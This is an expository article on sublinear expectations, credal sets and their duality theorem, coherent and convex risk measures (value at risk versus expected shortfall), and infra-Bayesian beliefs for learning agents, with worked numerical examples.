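# Sublinear Expectations, Coherent Risk Measures and Infradistributions

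## Expectations, sets of probabilities and their duality, 1973 to 1991

Sublinear expectations, coherent risk measures and infradistributions are ways of valuing an uncertain payoff when no single probability distribution can be trusted. The probabilist Shige Peng developed sublinear expectations within stochastic analysis. Researchers in mathematical finance introduced coherent risk measures in the late 1990s to work out how much capital a bank should hold against a position. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infradistributions in 2020 to represent the beliefs of artificial agents whose world is too complicated for them to model exactly. All three rest on a theorem that matches rules for valuing payoffs with sets of probability distributions. Statisticians and economists had versions of this theorem by 1991.

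The usual way to value an uncertain payoff is by its expected value, the sum of each outcome's payoff times its probability. This requires one probability for each outcome, but sometimes the evidence doesn't support any particular number. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, in either urn, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. Expected value with a single probability for drawing black from urn B can't account for these preferences. Indifference between the colours means that probability must be 1/2, which would make a bet on urn B exactly as good as a bet on urn A.

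The answer in this literature is to keep many distributions at once and judge each bet by the worst of them. A *payoff* is a real-valued function on the possible outcomes, where larger is better. An *expectation functional* assigns a number to each payoff. A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions that serves as a belief. Bickis credits the name to Isaac Levi in *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary. The *lower expectation* of a payoff is its smallest expected value over the credal set, and the *upper expectation* is its largest. If the chance of black from urn B lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on black and a bet on red each have lower expectation $40, while either bet on urn A is worth $50, so ranking bets by lower expectation gives Ellsberg's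 pattern of preferring urn A for both colors.

Signs cause a lot of confusion when people compare these fields, so here are the conversion rules:

upper(f) = −lower(−f)

risk(f) = −lower(f)

The upper expectation adds no information to the lower one, because the worst case for −f is the best case for f. Risk is the negative of the lower expectation, so a larger number is worse.

Suppose there are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the probability p of outcome 1 can be anywhere in [0.3, 0.6]. A pair gives the payoff on each outcome, so (0, 10) pays nothing on outcome 0 and 10 on outcome 1.

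| Payoff | Expected value at p = 0.3 | Expected value at p = 0.6 | Lower | Upper | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 10) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| (10, 0) | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | −4 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| (0, −10) | −3 | −6 | −6 | −3 | 6 |

Expected value is a straight-line function of p, so only the ends of the interval matter. (For the same reason, convexity is harmless here: the bare pair {0.3, 0.6} gives the same lower expectations as the whole interval. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, makes this point for sets of distributions in general.)

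The payoffs (0, 10) and (10, 0) have lower expectations 3 and 4, but their sum pays 10 for certain, so its lower expectation is 10 rather than 7. The value of p that minimizes the expectation of one payoff maximizes that of the other, so no single p gives both minimums. An ordinary expected value is additive, so it can't reflect this kind of hedging.

### The theorem for finitely many outcomes

Suppose there are n outcomes, so that a payoff is a list of n numbers, and write P(f) for the expected value of f under the distribution P. Let L be an expectation functional, and consider these properties:

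- Monotone: if f never pays more than g, then L(f) ≤ L(g).
- Constant-preserving: L(c) = c for a sure payoff c.
- Superadditive: L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).
- Positively homogeneous: L(λf) = λL(f) for every λ ≥ 0.

By the theorem, L has all four properties exactly when there is a nonempty credal set C such that, for every payoff f, L(f) is the minimum of P(f) over P in C. This C is unique.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose L is the lower expectation of C. For every P in C, P(f) is monotone in f, equals c when f is the constant c, and scales with λ ≥ 0. Taking the minimum over C preserves these properties. For superadditivity, let P be a member of C that minimizes the expectation of f + g. Then L(f + g) = P(f) + P(g) ≥ L(f) + L(g), because L(f) and L(g) are minimums over C.

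The proof of the other direction constructs a credal set from the four properties alone, using the separating hyperplane theorem. In the plane, the theorem guarantees that if a point lies outside a convex region, some straight line has the region on one side and the point on the other (the line may touch either of them). With n coordinates, the line becomes a hyperplane, the set of points where some weighted sum of the coordinates takes a fixed value. The theorem therefore gives a list of weights, not all zero, which the proof turns into probabilities.

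1. Sure amounts pass straight through L, that is, L(f + c) = L(f) + c. Superadditivity gives L(f + c) ≥ L(f) + c. Applied to the sum of f + c and −c, it also gives L(f) ≥ L(f + c) − c, and the two inequalities together make an equality.
2. Fix a payoff g and shift it to g′ = g − L(g), so that L(g′) = 0. Let A be the set of all payoffs that L values above zero. A is convex, because superadditivity and homogeneity make a mixture worth at least the mixture of the values. The point g′ lies outside A. So there are weights w, not all zero, with w(f) ≥ w(g′) for every f in A, where w(f) is the weighted sum of the entries of f.
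3. If f is in A, so is tf for every t > 0. Were w(f) negative, a large t would push w(tf) below w(g′). Hence w(f) ≥ 0 everywhere on A. Letting t shrink to zero instead gives w(g′) ≤ 0.
4. Take the payoff that pays 1 on outcome i and nothing elsewhere, and add a small sure amount ε. By monotonicity L values it at ε or more, so it lies in A and w gives it a value of at least zero. As ε goes to zero, only the weight on outcome i remains, so that weight is not negative. Dividing all the weights by their total yields a probability distribution P.
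5. For any payoff f, the payoff f − L(f) + ε lies in A, so P(f) ≥ L(f) − ε for every ε > 0, and therefore P(f) ≥ L(f). For g itself, w(g′) ≤ 0 means P(g) ≤ L(g). So P(g) = L(g).

Let C be the set of all distributions P with P(f) ≥ L(f) for every payoff f. This set is closed and convex. For each payoff g, we have just found a P in C with P(g) = L(g), so L(g) is the minimum of P(g) over C, which completes the proof of existence.

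A lower expectation determines its credal set uniquely. If two credal sets differ, one contains a distribution that the other lacks. Separating that distribution from the other set gives a payoff f whose expectation under the distribution is strictly below its minimum expectation over the other set, so the two lower expectations differ at f.

In the two-outcome example, the payoff (0, 1) has lower expectation 0.3, which restricts C to p ≥ 0.3. The payoff (1, 0) has lower expectation 0.4, which restricts C to 1 − p ≥ 0.4, or p ≤ 0.6. Together these constraints recover the interval [0.3, 0.6].

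Many authors work instead with the upper expectation, which is subadditive rather than superadditive, so upper(f + g) ≤ upper(f) + upper(g). Martin (2022) gives this version in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*. With infinitely many outcomes, the same kind of argument still works on bounded payoffs, but the separation step may produce probabilities that are only finitely additive. These add up correctly over finitely many disjoint events but may not do so over an infinite sequence of them.

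### Convex conjugates

For each payoff g, the proof constructed a linear function of payoffs that is never below L and equals L at g. The same construction works for concave functionals that lack some of the four properties. A functional is concave if its value at a mixture of two payoffs is at least the same mixture of its values at the two payoffs.

Take a concave functional h and a list of weights w. The linear function w(f) may dip below h in places. The *convex conjugate* of h records the smallest constant that lifts it clear:

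h\*(w) = sup over f of [h(f) − w(f)]

(Textbooks usually define conjugates for convex functions, which changes some signs.) When there are finitely many outcomes, this table of constants loses nothing. The functional comes back as

h(f) = inf over w of [w(f) + h\*(w)]

so h is the lower edge of all the lifted linear functions that rest on it.

For a lower expectation, the constant h\*(w) is 0 if w is in the credal set and infinite otherwise, so the conjugate specifies only the credal set. In the earlier example with the interval [0.3, 0.6], the weights (0.2, 0.8) correspond to p = 0.8, which is outside the interval. The payoff (10, 0) has lower expectation 4 and weighted sum 2, a gap of 2. The payoff (1000, 0) has a gap of 200. Because L is positively homogeneous, scaling up a payoff scales up its gap by the same factor, so no finite constant closes the gap for every payoff.

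Without homogeneity, intermediate constants appear. Let h(f) be the smaller of the expected value at p = 0.5 and the expected value at p = 0.8 plus 1. Then (1, 0) is worth 0.5, but (10, 0) is worth 3, not 5. The distribution with p = 0.8 now enters the description of h with a constant of 1, so it affects only payoffs whose expected value is more than 1 lower at p = 0.8 than at p = 0.5. Convex risk measures have this form. The total of the weights can also vary. It must equal 1 if h(f + c) = h(f) + c, but without that rule, distributions can be scaled up or down. Infradistributions allow both intermediate constants and scaled distributions.

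### Robust statistics: a neighbourhood of a model

The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test between two exactly specified distributions, but a statistician often knows the distributions only approximately. In *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, Huber and Strassen (1973) replaced each distribution with a set of distributions and looked for the test with the best worst-case performance. They showed that for sets of a certain kind, this test is an ordinary Neyman–Pearson test between two fixed distributions, one representing each set.

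The neighbourhoods that Buja describes contain every distribution Q that gives each event A a probability of at most (1 − ε)P(A) + ε + δ, where P is the idealized model and ε and δ are small. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an event that has probability 0.5 in the model may have any probability from 0.45 to 0.55. Huber and Strassen used the set to represent the error of a model rather than anyone's beliefs, and its size depended on how far the data might depart from the idealized model.

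The 1973 theory covered sets of probabilities whose upper probabilities are *2-alternating*. The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that the set allows it, and 2-alternating means that upper(A or B) + upper(A and B) ≤ upper(A) + upper(B) for all events A and B. For these sets, the Choquet integral gives the upper expectation directly from the upper probabilities of events, by adding up the upper probabilities that the payoff exceeds each successive threshold. The theory therefore established the correspondence between sets and functionals for this special class. The version for finitely many outcomes and arbitrary credal sets is usually traced to Huber's textbook *Robust Statistics* (1981).

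The upper and lower expectations over a set of probabilities equal Choquet integrals only for a special class of sets. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives an example outside this class with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second result may depend on the first in any way. The expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution in the set, but the Choquet integral gives a range from 1/2 to 3/2.

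More generally, bounds on the probabilities of events do not determine a credal set. Walley considers a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose, and someone who judges that not winning is at least as probable as winning, winning at least as probable as drawing, and drawing at least as probable as losing. These judgements confine the distribution to a triangle, in which a win has probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has lower expectation 0 over the triangle. Its lower expectation is −1/6 over the set of all distributions that satisfy those six bounds, because that larger set includes the distribution (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), in which a draw is more probable than a win. The theorem would therefore be false if it were stated with probabilities of events in place of values of payoffs.

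### Walley: prices for bets

Bruno de Finetti equated a person's probability for an event with the single fair price at which the person would both buy and sell a bet on it. In 1961, C. A. B. Smith questioned whether someone who declines to buy at a price must be willing to sell at it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. In his 1991 book, Peter Walley developed a full theory in which the buying and selling prices can differ.

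Walley calls a bounded payoff a gamble. Its *lower prevision* is the highest price at which a person will buy it (strictly, the supremum of such prices), and its *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which the person will sell it. In terms of trade, the sign rule holds because selling f for 5 is the same transaction as buying −f for −5.

Miranda uses a draw from an urn to show which prices are reasonable. Prize f1 pays €10,000 for a green ball, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Prize f2 pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. A contestant who pays €5,000 for f1 and €5,500 for f2 has spent €10,500 and can win at most €10,000, which is a *sure loss*. Lowering the second price to €4,000 avoids this.

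A subtler fault remains if the contestant also refuses to sell f2 for less than €6,000. Buying f1 for €5,000 changes the contestant's wealth by +5,000, 0 or −5,000, depending on the colour. Selling f2 for €5,000 changes it by +5,000, 0 or −4,000, which is never worse. Someone who accepts the purchase should accept the sale too, so the €6,000 minimum is too high. Walley's condition of *coherence* rules out both faults.

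When the gambles form a linear space, L is coherent exactly when it is superadditive and positively homogeneous and L(f) is at least the smallest value of f. These three conditions are equivalent to the theorem's longer list of properties. If g ≥ f, then L(g) ≥ L(f) + L(g − f) ≥ L(f), so L is monotone. For a sure amount c, L(c) ≥ c and L(−c) ≥ −c, and superadditivity gives L(c) + L(−c) ≤ L(0) = 0, so L(c) = c. Walley's lower envelope theorem then matches coherent lower previsions one-to-one with closed convex sets of finitely additive probabilities.

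On this reading the prices come first, and the credal set contains every distribution they don't exclude. None of these distributions has to be the true one. As Miranda points out, though, we can assume that the set contains the true distribution and treat its members as candidates for a distribution that the person knows imperfectly. The lower expectations are the same under both interpretations.

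### Gilboa and Schmeidler: preferences between acts

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler started from a person's choices, which are more basic, in a 1986 working paper that became a journal article in 1989. The person ranks *acts*, each of which assigns a lottery over prizes to each state of the world. Some of the axioms are standard: the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high.

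Two of the axioms are distinctive. *Certainty-independence* requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, never changes the preference between them. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third act, which rules out a preference for hedging. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

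Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's ranking of acts satisfies these axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed convex set of probabilities, the person ranks acts by their smallest expected utility over the set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

Certainty-independence yields homogeneity and the rule L(f + c) = L(f) + c, and uncertainty aversion yields superadditivity. The two-outcome example illustrates the last step, with payoffs now in units of utility. The payoff (0, 10) is worth 3 and (10, 0) is worth 4, so uncertainty aversion does not apply, because it requires indifference. Adding a sure 1 to (0, 10) gives (1, 11), which is worth 4, so the person is indifferent between (1, 11) and (10, 0). Uncertainty aversion then makes their half-and-half mixture, a sure 5.5, worth at least 4. The added 1 contributes half a unit to that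 mixture, so the half-and-half mixture of the original payoffs is worth at least 3.5, the average of 3 and 4. Doubling, by homogeneity, gives superadditivity. The rest of the proof separates convex sets, much as in the finite case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted the set in two ways. It can contain the priors that a person considers possible when there is too little information to settle on one. It can also be the set of possible distributions in a statistical decision problem, in which case the axioms support Abraham Wald's minimax rule of choosing the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In finance, Föllmer and Schied (2002) presented their representation theorems for risk measures as close relatives of Gilboa and Schmeidler's result.

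Interpreting the set of probabilities as a person's beliefs is problematic, however. Hill (2018) discusses a common objection in *Decision under Uncertainty*. If the set for an urn of unknown composition contains every probability from 0 to 1, a bet on black from it ranks below a bet on black from an urn known to hold 1 black ball and 99 white ones, which seems far too cautious. A person with the narrower set [0.4, 0.6] does not rank the bets this way, but the set may be narrower because the person has more information or because the person minds uncertainty less. We cannot determine which from the person's preferences, because for people with the same utility function, being more averse to uncertainty is equivalent to having a larger set. A set derived from choices therefore mixes belief with taste, and the duality theorem cannot separate them.

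### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment, a situation called non-realizability. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained why ordinary Bayesian beliefs struggle with it. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. A Bayesian agent can only average over distributions it can compute, so it always makes a definite prediction about the odd bits, which may be badly wrong. A credal set can contain every distribution under which the even bits are 0, with no restriction on the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses of this kind and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Each set represents a property the world might have, and the agent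 can learn and exploit that property without modelling the rest. Kosoy credited the convex sets to existing work on imprecise probability and said the new parts were the link to reinforcement learning and a generalization of the sets. The generalization was needed for updating. If an agent with a credal set conditions each distribution on what it observes, it may then prefer a different action from the one it had planned. Gilboa and Schmeidler had worked out an updating rule for this problem in 1993. To handle updating, Kosoy and Appel moved from credal sets to monotone concave functionals, whose conjugates attach a constant to each scaled distribution, and used that constant to track what the agent would have received if the observation had been different.

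## Coherent risk measures, 1997 to 2002

The theorem that matches functionals with sets of distributions reached finance in the late 1990s through work on bank capital. A bank holds a position, such as a bond portfolio, whose value a year from now is uncertain, and a regulator must decide how much capital to require before accepting it. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath addressed this problem in a short magazine article, "Thinking coherently" (1997), and then in a full paper, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). In the paper, they proposed four properties that a capital requirement should have and examined the methods then in use, including the margin rules of American exchanges and regulators and quantile-based methods, of which the best known is value at risk.

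A position here is a payoff, meaning its net worth in each outcome at the end of the period. The convention is to discount payoffs by the risk-free interest rate, so that a dollar of capital today is still worth one dollar at the end.

### Four axioms for a capital requirement

Write ρ(f) for the capital that the payoff f requires. A negative number means that the bank could take money out. A *coherent risk measure* is a functional ρ with these properties:

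- Monotone: if f never pays less than g, then ρ(f) ≤ ρ(g). A position that does at least as well in every outcome needs no more capital.
- Cash-invariant: ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c for a sure amount c. Cash in reserve counts in full, so adding ρ(f) in cash brings the requirement to exactly zero.
- Subadditive: ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g). Combining two positions creates no extra risk.
- Positively homogeneous: ρ(λf) = λρ(f) for every λ ≥ 0. A position twice the size needs twice the capital.

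There are two practical reasons to require subadditivity. Without it, a bank could reduce its capital requirement by splitting into two companies. Subadditivity also lets a bank control its total risk by setting a limit for each trading desk. If two desks each stay within a risk limit of 50, the bank as a whole stays within 100, and head office does not need to know how the desks' positions interact. In a talk abstract also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, like the paper, Heath complained that value at risk does not allow a firm to allocate limits among its activities.

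Subadditivity already gives ρ(2f) ≤ 2ρ(f). Homogeneity makes this an equality, on the grounds that two copies of the same position gain and lose together and so offer no diversification. Later authors dropped the homogeneity axiom.

If L(f) = −ρ(f), the axioms become the four properties in the theorem for finitely many outcomes. Only cash invariance looks different, because the theorem has L(c) = c for constants c in its place. Homogeneity gives ρ(0) = 0, so cash invariance implies L(c) = c. The first step of the theorem's proof shows the converse.

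### Acceptance sets

A regulator could also begin with a list of acceptable positions and work out the capital from there. The *acceptance set* of ρ contains every payoff that needs no extra capital:

A = {f : ρ(f) ≤ 0}

The risk measure comes back from the set as the smallest amount of cash that makes a position acceptable:

ρ(f) = inf {m : f + m is in A}

In the example with two outcomes, the probability p of outcome 1 lies anywhere in [0.3, 0.6], and a payoff is acceptable if its expected value is at least zero throughout the interval. The payoff (10, −20), which gives 10 in outcome 0 and −20 in outcome 1, has expected value 1 at p = 0.3 but −8 at p = 0.6, so it is unacceptable. Adding 8 in cash makes it (18, −12), whose expected values at the two ends are 9 and 0. The risk of the original payoff is therefore 8.

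Going from ρ to A and back always returns ρ, but going from a set to ρ and back can add positions on the set's boundary. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and a regulator accepts only payoffs that are positive in all of them. Then ρ(f) = −min f, so a payoff that is exactly zero in its worst outcome also needs no capital and is added to the set. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, state the condition that prevents this: if f + m is acceptable for every m > 0, then f must be acceptable too.

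The axioms correspond to properties of the set A. Monotonicity means that anything at least as good as an acceptable payoff is acceptable. For a monotone and cash-invariant ρ, coherence means that A is a convex cone, so mixtures and positive multiples of acceptable payoffs are acceptable. This implies subadditivity. For any ε > 0, the payoffs f + ρ(f) + ε and g + ρ(g) + ε are both in A. Their sum is twice their average, so it is also in A, and therefore ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g) + 2ε. Letting ε go to zero gives ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g).

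### Why value at risk fails

*Value at risk* at level α is the smallest amount of cash that, when added to a position, brings the probability of a loss down to α or less. J.P. Morgan popularized it in the 1990s with its RiskMetrics package, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, adopted it as the reference measure for market risk. Its acceptance set contains the positions that lose money with probability at most α. This set is a cone, because multiplying a position by a positive number doesn't change the probability of a loss, but it isn't convex.

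Suppose that two bonds default independently, each with probability 0.04, and that each loses 100 if it defaults and otherwise neither gains nor loses. At the 5% level each bond has value at risk 0, because 0.04 is below 0.05. For the pair, the probability of at least one default is 1 − 0.96², or 0.0784, which is above 0.05. Adding 100 in cash leaves only the double default as a loss, with probability 0.0016. So the pair has value at risk 100, although each bond alone has 0.

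This creates a perverse incentive. An investor needs no capital to hold one whole bond but needs 50 to spread the same money over half of each. The example doesn't depend on independence. Föllmer and Weber need only two events that each have probability at most α and whose union has probability above α. For each event, a bet that loses when it occurs is acceptable, but holding both bets is not.

The size of the loss doesn't affect the value at risk either. If a default lost 10,000 instead of 100, each bond would still have value at risk 0.

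Value at risk is subadditive when the positions are jointly normally distributed. In that case, value at risk at 5% is the expected loss plus about 1.645 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. Subadditivity also holds at any other level up to 50%. But a loan that either pays in full or defaults is far from normally distributed, and so are many positions that contain options.

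### Expected shortfall

The standard repair is *expected shortfall*, which Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, describe as the average loss in the worst 100α% of cases. Other authors call it average value at risk or conditional value at risk. For one of the bonds at the 5% level, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it doesn't:

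(0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80

For the pair, the worst 5% of cases begins with the double default, which has probability 0.0016 and loses 200. The remaining 0.0484 comes from cases with a single default:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

This is far below 160, the sum for the two bonds separately, so holding both earns a credit for diversification.

The calculation for the pair used only part of the event "exactly one bond defaults", whose full probability is 0.0768. Coherence depends on this partial counting. The 1999 paper had defined a *tail conditional expectation*, the average loss given that the payoff is at or below the quantile that defines value at risk. For one bond that quantile is 0, so every outcome is at or below it and the average loss is 4.

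| Position | Value at risk, 5% | Tail conditional expectation, 5% | Expected shortfall, 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bond | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Second bond | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Both bonds | 100 | 102.0 | 103.2 |

So tail conditional expectation isn't subadditive either. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two bonds that never default together. For continuous distributions, the two quantities are equal.

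The 1999 paper also defined a *worst conditional expectation*, the largest average loss over all events with probability above α. It is coherent, but it depends on which events the model contains. In the model with just the two bonds, the worst such event for the first bond is "at least one default", with an average loss of 4/0.0784, or about 51. If the model also includes an independent fair coin toss, it contains a smaller event, in which either the first bond defaults, or only the second does and the coin lands heads. The average loss over this event is 4/0.0592, or about 67.6. Expected shortfall is 80 in both models because it depends only on the distribution of the payoff.

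Expected shortfall is also continuous in α. As α rises from 3.9% to 4%, the bond's value at risk drops from 100 to 0. Its expected shortfall is 100 at both levels, then falls to about 97.6 at 4.1%.

Expected shortfall requires capital of 80 for a bond that needed none under value at risk. Föllmer and Weber report that it is still the smallest convex risk measure that depends only on the payoff's distribution and never falls below value at risk, provided the probability space is rich enough to contain a continuous random quantity. Herdegen and Munari's *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) reports that expected shortfall has replaced value at risk as the reference measure for market risk in the Basel III rules. The Swiss Solvency Test for insurers also uses expected shortfall, according to the same paper, but the European Union's Solvency II rules for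 insurers still use value at risk. Value at risk does have an advantage in estimation, because a quantile is less sensitive to errors in the extreme tail.

### The representation theorem

With finitely many outcomes, ρ is coherent exactly when there is a nonempty credal set C such that

ρ(f) = max over P in C of P(−f)

so the capital requirement is the largest expected loss over a set of distributions.

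The theorem can be interpreted in terms of stress tests. SPAN, the margin system that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange developed, revalues a portfolio under a short list of price and volatility moves and bases the margin on the largest loss. Each scenario is equivalent to a probability distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome, so the largest loss over the list is a coherent risk measure. Conversely, the theorem shows that every coherent risk measure is a stress test of this kind, provided that scenarios can be any probability distributions, not only single outcomes.

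Mathematically, this restated the known theorem for lower expectations with the sign reversed. Föllmer and Knispel point out in *Convex Risk Measures* that the axioms and the representation both appear in chapter 10 of Huber's *Robust Statistics*, under the name of upper expectations. Artzner and colleagues acknowledge this. They had found their own proof before a referee told them about Huber's book, and the published proof just matches their axioms with Huber's properties.

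The four gave the theorem a use. They interpreted the functional's value as an amount of money that a regulator could demand, justified each axiom in terms of capital, and showed that a widely used method failed the axioms. Delbaen's *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (2002) extended the definition to infinitely many outcomes, where the representation by ordinary, countably additive probabilities requires an extra continuity condition.

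### The set behind expected shortfall

Expected shortfall under the model P is coherent, so some credal set generates it. The theorem's proof shows that this set consists of every probability distribution Q under which the expected loss on each payoff is at most its expected shortfall.

Start with the payoff that loses 1 on outcome i and pays nothing otherwise. Its expected loss under Q is qᵢ. Its expected shortfall is pᵢ/α, or 1 if pᵢ is larger than α. So every Q in the set must satisfy

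qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α for every outcome i

It remains to show that these caps are enough. Herdegen and Munari do this for finitely many outcomes with a short calculation. List the distinct payoffs in increasing order, x₁ < x₂ < … , and let pₖ and qₖ now be the probabilities of the payoff xₖ under P and Q. Let x_K be the payoff at which the running total of the pₖ first reaches α. Then

ES(f) = −x_K + Σ over k < K of (x_K − xₖ) pₖ/α

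Q(−f) = −x_K + Σ over k < K of (x_K − xₖ) qₖ − Σ over k > K of (xₖ − x_K) qₖ

Because of the caps, the first sum in the second line is at most the sum in the first line. The last sum only reduces the expected loss. Hence Q(−f) ≤ ES(f) for every Q that respects the caps. Equality holds for the Q that assigns the full cap to every payoff below x_K, nothing to the payoffs above x_K, and the remaining probability to x_K.

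With infinitely many outcomes, the cap of 1/α applies to the density of Q relative to P, which is the factor by which Q multiplies the probabilities in P. Herdegen and Munari trace the first complete proof, for bounded payoffs, to the 2002 edition of Föllmer and Schied's textbook *Stochastic Finance*.

Suppose four payoffs, −8, 0, 4 and 8, are equally likely and α = 1/2. The worst half of the cases is −8 and 0, so the expected shortfall is 4. In the dual formula, Q can give each outcome at most twice its original probability of 1/4, or 1/2. The distributions that satisfy these caps form an octahedron inside the tetrahedron of all distributions on four outcomes. At each of the octahedron's six corners, two outcomes have probability 1/2 each. Expected loss is linear in Q, so its maximum occurs at a corner.

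| Outcomes with probability 1/2 each | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| −8 and 0 | 4 |
| −8 and 4 | 2 |
| −8 and 8 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | −2 |
| 0 and 8 | −4 |
| 4 and 8 | −6 |

The largest entry is 4, as it should be. A smaller α loosens the caps. At α = 0.3 each outcome may have probability up to 5/6, so the worst distribution puts 5/6 on −8 and 1/6 on 0, and the shortfall is about 6.67. When α ≤ 1/4, the caps no longer bind, so the set contains every distribution and the shortfall is the worst loss, 8. At α = 1 the set contains only P, and the shortfall is −1, the negative of the expected payoff.

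This example makes it harder to read a credal set as a belief. Expected shortfall starts from a single distribution P, which is not in doubt, and the set arises purely from the decision to focus on the worst cases. For one of the bonds, the distribution that attains the shortfall of 80 gives default a probability of 0.8. This distribution is a stress test that nobody needs to believe. Two institutions with the same P but different levels of α will have different sets. Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences raised the same difficulty.

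### Large positions

In the example with p in [0.3, 0.6], the payoff (10, −4) has an expected value of at least 1.6 for every such p, so it needs no capital. Because the acceptance set is a cone, a position a million times as large needs none either. The bank could even withdraw 1.6 million, although the larger position loses 4 million on outcome 1, which may have a probability as high as 0.6. Föllmer and Weber call positive homogeneity questionable from a financial point of view.

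In an illiquid market, a position's loss can grow faster than its size. Suppose a share costs $10 today and falls to $8 in a bad year. An investor with 1,000 shares sells them at about $8 and loses $2,000. An investor with a million shares can't sell them all at that price, because selling so many drives the price down. If the shares sell for $5 on average, the investor loses $5 million, whereas scaling up the smaller investor's loss would give $2 million.

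Artzner and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that the effect of a position's size on its selling price belongs in the payoff. On this view the million shares are a different payoff, worse than 1,000 copies of the small one, and the axioms remain reasonable for payoffs. This is consistent, but the bank must then model the price impact of its own sales in every outcome before it measures any risk, and the axiom doesn't protect a regulator who works with market prices. The argument also doesn't address the million-fold bet, whose payoff does scale with its size. In the early 2000s Heath himself, Föllmer and Schied, and Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin independently replaced homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker requirement of convexity, which allows the capital for a position to grow faster than its size.

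## Convex risk measures and relaxed cash invariance, 2002 to 2011

A *convex risk measure* is monotone and cash-invariant, like a coherent one, but a single condition replaces subadditivity and homogeneity:

ρ(tf + (1 − t)g) ≤ tρ(f) + (1 − t)ρ(g) for every t between 0 and 1

Under a convex risk measure, a blend of two positions needs no more capital than the same blend of their separate requirements. Heath presented the idea in a plenary lecture in Paris in 2000. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, each published a duality theorem for these measures. Insurance mathematicians were already using such functionals with the sign reversed. Föllmer and Knispel point to Deprez and Gerber, who had studied them as rules for setting premiums but without the dual formula.

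Every coherent risk measure is convex, because subadditivity bounds ρ(tX + (1 − t)Y) by ρ(tX) + ρ((1 − t)Y), and homogeneity takes out the factors t and 1 − t. If ρ(0) = 0, any two of convexity, subadditivity and homogeneity imply the third, so a convex risk measure that is not homogeneous cannot be subadditive.

Under convexity, a position λ ≥ 1 times as large still needs at least λ times the capital, and it may need more. This is because the payoff f is a blend of λf and 0 with weight 1/λ on λf, so ρ(f) ≤ ρ(λf)/λ. The drawback for the regulator is that a bank with one very large position may now be able to reduce its total requirement by splitting into two companies, which subadditivity was meant to prevent.

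Illiquid markets and limits on hedging were two motives for the change. Suppose there are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the regulator accepts a position only if it never loses money. The bank may add a hedge that costs nothing, loses 1 on outcome 0 and gains 1 on outcome 1, but it may hold at most 5 units. With all 5 units, the payoff (10, −4) becomes (5, 1), so the bank can withdraw 1 and the risk is −1. The doubled payoff (20, −8) becomes (15, −3), so its risk is 3. Without the limit, 7 units would turn the first payoff into (3, 3) and 14 would turn the second into (6, 6), so doubling the position would double its risk.

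### The penalty formula

With finitely many outcomes, ρ is a convex risk measure exactly when there is a *penalty function* α, which assigns a real number or +∞ to each probability distribution Q, such that for every payoff f

ρ(f) = sup over Q of [Q(−f) − α(Q)]

Here Q(−f) is the expected loss under Q, as before. The letter α, which stood for a tail probability in value at risk, is also the standard letter for a penalty. The formula is still a stress test, but a distribution now affects the capital requirement only if its expected loss is large enough to outweigh its penalty.

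One direction is quick. For a fixed Q, the expression Q(−f) − α(Q) is monotone, cash-invariant and convex in f, and taking the supremum preserves all three properties. For the other direction, let A be the acceptance set, the payoffs with ρ(f) ≤ 0, and define

α(Q) = sup over f in A of Q(−f)

The penalty α(Q) is the largest expected loss under Q among the positions that the regulator accepts. If the regulator accepts positions that would lose heavily under Q, it is not taking Q very seriously, so Q gets a large penalty.

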